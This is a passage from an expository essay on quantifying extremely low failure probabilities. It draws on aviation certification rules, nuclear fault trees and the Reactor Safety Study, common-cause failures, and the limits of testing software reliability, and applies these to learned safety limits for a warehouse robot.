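The last step is an error budget with 100 equal shares, so a landing gear manufacturer can show that it has met its share without knowing anything about the autopilot. But nobody had counted the 100 conditions, and Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, calls the number in the European guidance an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its total would be three times the target even though every supplier had complied. The International Federation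 of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft may well have a different number of conditions that could cause a crash.

Regulators call a failure within this limit "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and EASA's guidance both define such terms separately in words and in numbers. Sassofia (2023) explains that, in words, an extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

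The two definitions agree fairly well for a single failure condition. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a failure at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening. But for 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents over the same period is six. It is reasonable not to anticipate any particular one of these failures, but it would be a mistake to anticipate none of them. (Many real failure conditions are probably well below the limit, so six is the most the rule allows and not a forecast.)

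The limit is also an average over flights. A failure that is dangerous only in icy weather can be much more likely than one in a billion on an icy day, because the calculation multiplies its probability by the chance of icy weather.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Aircraft must meet the one-in-a-billion limit and also withstand any single failure. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), engineers had to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aircraft still had to be able to land safely. They also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination of failures was extremely improbable. The FAA replaced that document in 2024 but kept the single-failure rule. The European rule, as Sassofia (2024) summarizes it, similarly requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result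 from a single failure.

An engineer can therefore never assume in the analysis that a part won't break, however good the evidence. One reason is that enough evidence is nearly impossible to collect. By the rule for clean trials, showing that one part fails at most once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. If the accident happens only when two independent parts fail in the same hour, each part needs a failure rate of only about 1 in 32,000 per hour, which 95,000 hours of testing without a failure could support. This reduction in testing is valid only if the two parts really do fail independently.

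A calculation also covers only the causes that somebody thought of. The FAA gives the example of structural parts within an aircraft's systems. Even if designers have shown that such a part withstands fatigue and damage, they can't assume from this alone that it won't fail, because it could fail for other reasons.

For some equipment, nobody can calculate a probability. Whether a faulty escape slide leads to deaths, for example, depends on the circumstances of the evacuation, which vary too much. The FAA therefore exempts cabin safety equipment from the probability requirement and instead demands particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. It also exempts certain brake failures, because another rule already ensures that a single failure can at most double the braking distance. Both solutions seem better than inventing a number. A team with a learned limit of unknown reliability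 could copy them, for example by making the robot lighter or slower to cap the harm that a wrong limit can do.

A wrong learned limit most resembles what aviation engineers call a latent failure, which nobody notices until something else goes wrong. US rules have restricted latent failures more tightly since 2024. When two failures would together be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, designers must show that further backup is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure is at most 1 in 1,000, and that once it is present the remaining risk of catastrophe is at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Without these caps, a design could meet the one-in-a-billion limit with a backup that was broken half the time, as long as the main part was reliable enough.

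If the learned speed limit is all that keeps the warehouse robot from injuring somebody, the robot would fail the single-failure rule whether the limit was 99.9% or 99.9999% likely to be correct. A bumper that cuts the motor on contact could be the second safeguard, but the designers would have to ensure that it can stop the robot at speeds above the learned limit. Otherwise, an error in the limit would make both safeguards fail.

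### Fault trees and cut sets

Nuclear engineers at first designed reactors to withstand a list of "credible" accidents, without using probabilities, as Bartel explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016). The list included a loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible. Deciding which accidents belonged on the list was a matter of judgement.

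Fault trees offered a way to calculate instead. Bell Labs developed them in 1962 for the US missile programme. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An early example, which Wellock (2021) reproduces in *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study*, concerns a household water heater. Its tank bursts if the pressure relief valve fails to open while the gas keeps burning. The gas keeps burning if the temperature sensor fails, the controller fails, or the gas valve sticks open. So

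tank bursts = relief valve fails AND (sensor fails OR controller fails OR gas valve fails).

A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the accident. It is minimal if no smaller combination within it would also cause the accident. The heater has three minimal cut sets, each consisting of the relief valve and one of the other three parts. If the relief valve, sensor and controller all fail, the tank also bursts, but this cut set isn't minimal because the relief valve and sensor failing would have been enough.

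Suppose the relief valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and each of the other parts has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, each minimal cut set has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the three add up to 3 in 100,000. This sum is the union bound, which is slightly higher than the exact probability of 2.97 in 100,000.

The tree also shows which improvements would help most. The relief valve is in every cut set, so halving its probability of failure halves the risk, while halving the sensor's reduces the risk by only a sixth. The heater would pass aviation's single-failure test because every cut set has at least two members.

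### What the discarded combinations add up to

A reactor's fault trees may have many millions of minimal cut sets. To keep the calculation manageable, analysts set a probability cutoff, and the program discards every cut set below it. Discarding any one of these sets is reasonable, but their combined probability can be significant.

Suppose an analysis keeps three cut sets, with yearly probabilities of 8, 5 and 2 in a million, for a total of 15 in a million. It discards 100,000 others, each with a yearly probability of at most one in a billion. Even the least likely cut set it keeps is at least 2,000 times as probable as any it discards. But together the discarded sets could total 100 in a million, nearly seven times the reported risk.

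Analysts can check the cutoff by having the program add up the probabilities of the sets it discards. If the program can't record each probability, multiplying the number of discarded sets by the cutoff still gives an upper limit on their sum. In this example, the analysts would need a cutoff of 1.5 in a trillion to be sure that 100,000 discarded sets add no more than 1% to the total.

More often, analysts lower the cutoff by a factor of ten at a time until the total settles. The American standard for reactor risk assessments suggests they can stop when the increases are shrinking and the latest is below 5%. The results might look like this.

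| Cutoff | Total yearly risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 in 100,000 | |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4.0 in 100,000 | 167% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 4.6 in 100,000 | 15% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.7 in 100,000 | 2% |

An analyst who stopped at the first row would have missed two thirds of the risk. A total that has stopped changing is good evidence that little is missing, although it can't rule out a huge number of even smaller cut sets.

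A more serious problem is that a cut set may fall below the cutoff only because the analysts wrongly assumed that its failures were independent. If four operator errors each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, their joint probability appears to be one in a trillion. But if the same misleading instrument could cause all four, the true figure might be 1 in 10,000. Analysts therefore often give human errors artificially high probabilities while the program is discarding cut sets, so that combinations like this are kept for examination, and put in realistic figures afterwards.

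A safety team could similarly pick out learned limits that came from the same sensor or the same afternoon of test drives, and temporarily assume they would all be wrong together, before it drops the small doubts about them.

### "Practical elimination"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design standard requires designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that would release a great deal of radioactivity, or release it too early for people to take shelter or leave. An accident meets this standard if it is physically impossible or if designers can consider it "with a high level of confidence to be extremely unlikely to arise".

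If a spent fuel pool has no drain, it is physically impossible to empty it through one, so ruling out that accident doesn't mean treating a high-confidence judgement as certain. Ruling out an extremely unlikely accident does, because the accident can still happen. An example is a sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor core. The definition also has two levels of uncertainty, much like a statistical certificate. The designers must show that the accident is very improbable and that they have good reason to trust this judgement.

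IAEA guidance doesn't allow designers to claim practical elimination solely because a calculated probability falls below some cutoff. They must also take any further reasonable measures that would reduce the risk, even if the calculated probability is very low. This is stricter than the threshold rule, which requires no more work once a claim has passed the threshold. It also leaves a good deal to judgement, since engineers and regulators can disagree about which measures are reasonable.

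### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But the pumps may share a power supply, a manufacturer or a maintenance crew. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, these common-cause failures alone occur one time in 10,000.

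| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the pumps failed independently, the third pump would make the system 1,000 times safer. In the last column it makes almost no difference, because whatever disables two pumps will usually disable the third as well. The money would be better spent on a pump of a different design with its own power supply.

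If two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the union bound limits the chance that at least one fails to 2 in 1,000, even if the failures share causes. The chance that both fail could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, so an analyst who doesn't know what the pumps have in common can't claim that two are safer than one. A fault tree calculation adds the probabilities of different cut sets, which can't understate their combined probability. It also multiplies the probabilities within each cut set, which can understate the chance that all those failures happen together unless they are independent or tend to exclude one another.

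Wellock describes how badly multiplying failure probabilities can mislead. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee, warned that a reactor's automatic shutdown system might fail when it was needed during a routine disturbance. He put the chance at about 1 in 1,000, allowing for common-cause failures from, for example, an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed the odds of such an accident were less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries estimated the odds at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

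Multiplying failure probabilities can easily produce an absurdly low number. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is one in a quadrillion, which is even lower than General Electric's figure. No conceivable amount of testing could confirm that number, and a single shared defect would make it wrong by a factor of billions.

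Analysts now usually include common-cause failures in the fault tree as separate events. They also revise their estimates when something goes wrong. For example, if inspectors find that poor maintenance disabled one valve, analysts raise the probability that it has also affected similar valves. According to a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), this increase is "often a substantial contributor" to how serious the deficiency is. But common-cause failures are rare, so the data are scarce, and according to another NRC report, analysts may also overestimate them.

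### Twenty-seven programs with the same weak spots

Engineers try to prevent common-cause failures by making safeguards different from one another. For software, they can ask several teams to write the same program separately and put the programs' outputs to a vote. They hope the teams will make unrelated mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification but didn't cooperate, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated cases.

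Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 125 cases. They did so on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the cases were harder than others, and the programmers made different mistakes on them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and experienced professionals might have done better than students. They also didn't show that voting is useless. Three programs may well be safer than one, but we can't calculate how much safer by multiplying their failure rates.

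The result gives reason to doubt that one learned limit can be checked against another. If two teams train separate models to predict a robot's stopping distance, both models will probably be least accurate in the same place, such as a wet ramp where nobody test-drove the robot. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation for two checks on the same program depended on a similar assumption of independence. Having different people write the code isn't enough to justify that assumption.

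### The study that expected one in a million

The first attempt to calculate the total risk from a reactor began in 1972. The Atomic Energy Commission badly needed a figure for that risk. Its 1957 study of the worst possible accident had estimated 3,400 deaths, and an unpublished 1965 update had raised the estimate to as many as 45,000, but neither could give a convincing probability. According to Wellock, one analysis based on the little operating experience available could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year.

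The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study, and Saul Levine of its staff ran the work from day to day. The NRC, which had by then taken over reactor regulation from the commission, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

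Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from an initial problem. Wellock gives the simple example of a parachute jump, where the event tree branches on whether the main parachute opens and, if not, whether the reserve does. A fault tree then gives the probability of a branch by tracing, for example, how the reserve might fail to open. The team did the same for broken pipes and other problems in a reactor.

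In May 1973, before most of the fault tree work, Rasmussen had told the commission to expect a probability of about one in a million for a serious core-melt accident. The draft of August 1974 estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that means a core melt about every 170 years, compared with every 10,000 years at one in a million. Operating experience alone could not have shown which estimate was right, because American power reactors of this type had run for only some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which is enough to support only a rate below about 1.5% per reactor per year.

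The study also changed ideas about risk by showing that most of it came from small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures rather than the dramatic accidents designers had concentrated on.

Its executive summary was much more reassuring. It estimated an individual's annual chance of being killed by an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. It claimed that the nuclear accident probabilities were uncertain by no more than a factor of five in either direction. Critics objected that the summary compared a very uncertain calculation with measured risks.

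### What the reviewers found in 1978

The NRC appointed a seven-member group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method "sound" and urged the NRC to use it more. The study had made reactor safety analysis more rational and had mapped many of the ways accidents could develop. The group complained that the NRC was still paying too little attention to the small leaks and human errors the study had identified.

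Lewis and colleagues were much more critical of the numbers. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty was "greatly understated". Many of the data were inadequate, the study team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures properly, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. Lewis's group also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it.

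The group was equally unhappy with what Rasmussen's team had left out. It doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk. In March 1975 a worker's candle had started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned through cables and disabled several safety systems at once, which is how a common cause defeats backup equipment. The operators still managed to cool the reactor, partly by improvising. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the study had not accounted for this adaptability, so some of its errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were.

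No fault tree can include everything, so Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave something out, so an analyst may not omit fires merely because nobody has shown that they matter.

Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, did not share its confidence in the method. He doubted that anybody could apply it well enough to be highly confident that a core melt was much less likely than experience had already shown it to be.

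The NRC partly rejected the study in early 1979. That March, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had warned about just this sort of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, and its reputation recovered. Regulators began to apply its findings. Bartel lists later milestones, including a 1995 NRC policy statement endorsing probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC now combines these calculations with engineering judgement, which is close to what the reviewers had recommended. They had advised against using the method to determine absolute risks without adequate data, but thought it valuable for finding weak points and deciding where to focus effort.

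### Two reactors on one site

For decades most analyses considered one reactor at a time. Interest in accidents that affect a whole site grew after 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, estimate the risk at an American site with two nearly identical reactors. They put the core damage frequency of each reactor at 12.5 in 100,000 per year of operation, and the frequency of core damage to both together at 1.3 in 100,000, about a tenth of that. If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be about 1.6 in 100 million, roughly 800 times lower than the estimate.

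Earthquakes account for 53% of the combined risk. Loss of the water supply that cools other equipment accounts for 25%, loss of outside electricity for 14%, wind for 6% and fire for 2%. In the strongest earthquakes, damage to one reactor means damage to both. The 1975 study had treated fires and earthquakes, among other hazards, as negligible.

Cooper and Kuritzky didn't build a complete fault tree for the pair. They took the existing cut sets for one reactor and gave each a coupling factor, an estimate of how likely its failures are to affect the other reactor too. Suppose that an event such as a storm strikes both reactors, and that a particular cut set then damages the first with a yearly probability of *r*. If the coupling factor is *c* and the second reactor has a chance *p* of being damaged independently, the probability of damage to both is

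*r* × (*c* + *p* − *cp*).

If *r* is one in a million, *c* is 0.2 and *p* is 1 in 1,000, the result is about one in 5 million. Ignoring the coupling would give one in a billion. The coupling factors are crude because data on shared failures are scarce. Cooper and Kuritzky used 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1 for several other kinds of shared failure. They consider these values cautious, and their main results describe the plant in 2012, before it acquired extra portable equipment. The combined risk may therefore be lower than they estimate, but it is very unlikely to be as low as it would be if the failures were independent.

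For each type of event that could affect both reactors, they kept the cut sets that make up 95% of the single-reactor risk, usually a few hundred, and omitted the rest. After a loss of outside electricity, the risk of damage to both reactors was only about 5% of the single-reactor risk, or less. If most of the omitted cut sets had involved shared failures, they could therefore have contained as much two-reactor risk as the analysis found. This worst case probably didn't happen, but a team that reuses an old list of negligible risks for a new question should check the list again. The same applies to learned limits that a team approved for one robot and then gives to a whole fleet.

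### Risk models for AI

AI developers and regulators have begun to borrow these methods but have not got very far. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and concentrates on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways people might lose control of an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that means.

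In one approach, analysts estimate how often attackers try a particular attack, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much harm a success would do. They then ask experts how much an AI system would raise each figure, given its scores on tests of hacking ability. Another approach uses Bayesian networks to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold at which regulators should act. A third, adapted from nuclear risk assessment, gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and requires assessors to write down their assumptions.

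All of these face a worse form of the completeness problem that Lewis and colleagues raised. A reactor has a known design and a limited number of parts, whereas people can use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything, and it can fail in ways that nobody has listed. A model that covers a handful of scenarios may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues think such a figure can still help compare safeguards, but it is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough.

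Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but once in five if the same ability decides all of them. As with the reactor's pumps, multiplying the failure rates of the defender's five barriers may make them look far stronger than they are.

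Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related. Each connection also needs an estimate, and the workshop's participants worried that a very detailed model would look more accurate than its data allow. Like Barrett and colleagues, some hoped to get more estimates by using language models as experts, but those models could share a blind spot with the AI system they were judging.

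Nobody can check the final risk estimates against past disasters, as insurers do with floods, because these catastrophes haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of a cyberattack. They can also build several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the risk but identify the same safeguard as the most effective, that result is still useful. Nuclear engineers learned to use their own calculations in much the same way after 1978.

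The workshop's most practical suggestion for any team that treats uncertain claims as facts was to keep a register of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each assumption and the confidence it deserves. When something changes, the team can then see which assumptions to re-examine. Participants couldn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought the trigger should be a real change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack, and not just a calendar date.

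## What if the model behind the probability is wrong?

The warehouse robot's designers give each learned limit a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They calculated that figure by assuming that the test drives resembled normal work, that the sensors recorded them correctly and that the arithmetic was right. If any of these assumptions is false, the true chance could be almost anything. A register of assumptions shows where the figure might be wrong, but not how much to adjust it for that possibility.

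### The risk from a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

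Pr(X) = Pr(X given A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X given not A) × Pr(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, while the sound argument contributes slightly less than one in a billion. Your total should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at zero, your total would still be one in a million.

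The same thing happens to learned limits with impressive statistics. Say the designers calculate that a speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but there is a 1% chance that the test drives were unrepresentative, in which case the limit has a 10% chance of being wrong. The total chance that the limit is wrong is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility of unrepresentative test drives. Collecting enough data to reduce the calculated figure to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1 in 1,000.

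Uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than the experts think. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so correcting an error will nearly always raise it. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and you should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises your estimate to about one in 10 million.

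It is harder to estimate the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is. Their formula shows that nobody should rely on the argument's tiny probability of harm, but the probability that replaces it depends on a guess. A sensible starting point is the probability you would have given without the argument. For the robot, that might be based on how often engineers have found untested speed limits in similar warehouses to be too high.

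### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (the general science), its model (which applies the theory to the case) and its calculations (which produce the number). There are historical examples of each being wrong. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given the theory, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 97.9% chance of being sound.

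- In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so the theory was inadequate.
- In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy, when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.
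- In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

These cases show that serious errors happen, but not how often. Ord and colleagues use retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, to estimate the rate. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. But the estimate may be too high for physics, which could be less prone to error than medicine.

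Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of about one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. An influential paper on an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, used around 30 steps to put the annual risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

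The safety case for that accelerator did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the chance of harm.

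The best protection is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weak points. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear that it would create dangerous black holes. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays would already have done the damage. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail, but multiplying their chances of failure would be a mistake if they rely on the same physics.

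### Why testing can't settle very low rates

If arguments are unreliable, it is tempting to rely on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how little it can support. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

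of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. To expect a billion hours with even 50% confidence, the observer would first have to watch a billion. That is about 115,000 years of operation, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate for the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

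The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run in testing for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the average to 114,155 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114.

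Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help much either. The faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

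Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but note that it makes other doubts more important. Anyone relying on the results has to trust the software that runs the tests and the standard used to judge each output. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the simulator never produces the dangerous situation, a billion simulated hours without failure can't support a claim that the probability of failure is one in a billion.

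### Starting with confidence in the design

Aircraft software does get certified, and airliners have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by saying that engineers have good reason, even before testing, to believe that the software contains no critical faults. Engineers can combine this belief with a failure-free test through conservative Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities in the usual way but makes the most pessimistic assumption about whatever the evidence leaves open.

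Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that a program has no fault that could cause a critical failure. They know nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. A fault that caused failures every few minutes would have shown up in the test, and one that caused a failure every million years would probably never matter. The worst case is somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty program passes the test. The probability that the program then runs without failure for *r* times as long as the test is

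(0.95 + 0.05*s*^(1+*r*)) / (0.95 + 0.05*s*).

The engineers look for the *s* that makes this as low as possible. For *r* = 10 it is about 0.78, which gives 96.4%.

| Further operation without failure | Starting from ignorance | Starting with 95% confidence, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the test | 50% | 98.7% |
| 10 times as long | 9.1% | 96.4% |
| 100 times as long | 1.0% | 95.3% |

The last column never falls below 95%, however long the program runs, because a program without critical faults never has a critical failure. For comparison, in the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, a failure that just met the aviation limit had about a 6% chance of ever happening.

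Engineers also don't need assurance for the fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, and that experience with those aircraft could then support the next stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. If the original 95% was justified, the risks of the stages can't add up to more than 5%.

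Nearly all of the assurance comes from that 95% starting confidence, not from the test. If the starting confidence were only 60%, the figure for ten times the length of the test would fall from 96.4% to 69%.

### What the confidence rests on

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists the usual grounds for confidence in software. The software may have worked well elsewhere, experts may have analysed parts of it in detail, and the developers may have followed a good process. All of these are relevant but difficult to turn into a number.

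A record of past successes justifies less confidence than it seems to. If a company's method has produced *n* programs, all sufficiently reliable, and you knew nothing about the method beforehand, your confidence that the next program will also be sufficiently reliable should be (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that one program is usually similar enough to the next for the calculation to apply.

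Mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but they point out that a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They were also astonished that specialists still couldn't agree on what following a major safety standard showed about the resulting software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test whether standards justify confidence that software has no faults.

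Salako and Muhammad make the method more flexible by letting an assessor state only those beliefs about the failure rate that have strong evidence, such as an 80% probability that the program fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Their formulas then give the worst prediction consistent with those beliefs, even if the program has failed during testing. They warn that assumptions that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. An engineer therefore can't assume that a "conservative" figure from one safety case is conservative everywhere.

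The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts this, confidence in the program can rise at first and then fall towards zero, even though the program never fails. As a simplified example, suppose you are 99.9% sure that a program fails once in 10,000 uses and that your tests are independent. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses and that all your tests repeat essentially the same case. In the first situation, the program would pass 100,000 tests without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts. In the second, it would do so 99.9% of the time. After 100,000 tests without a failure, you should therefore be about 96% sure that your tests repeated the same case and that the program has the higher failure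 rate.

### When an accepted premise fails

Many results can depend on one accepted premise. Since 1999, computer scientists have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow conceded in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like its stronger version, but he thought an early disproof was unlikely. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Researchers had used the two versions to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another, and these arguments all failed at once. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)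 that their conclusions may still be true. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that for any input that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search, so it has no practical effect yet. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), two other widely believed assumptions about hard problems were refuted at about the same time. Computer scientists could easily tell which results were affected because they had stated them as "if the hypothesis is true, then …".

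The warehouse planner has no such labels, only a list of limits with probability 1. The ordinary rule for updating can never lower that probability. To prove this, let A be the claim that a limit is correct, and let E be any evidence that had a probability above zero.

1. Since Pr(A) = 1, Pr(not A) = 0.
2. "Not A and E" can't be more probable than "not A", so Pr(not A and E) = 0.
3. The updated probability of "not A" is Pr(not A and E) / Pr(E), which is 0 divided by a positive number.
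4. The updated probability of A is therefore still 1.

If the evidence had probability zero, step 3 would require dividing by zero, and the rule gives no answer at all.

Even a tiny doubt avoids this problem. Suppose the designers give a limit a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the robot then produces independent pieces of evidence that are each 100 times as likely if the limit is wrong as if it is right. After five pieces, the probability that the limit is wrong is 91%. If the initial chance is 0.1%, two pieces are enough to reach 91%.

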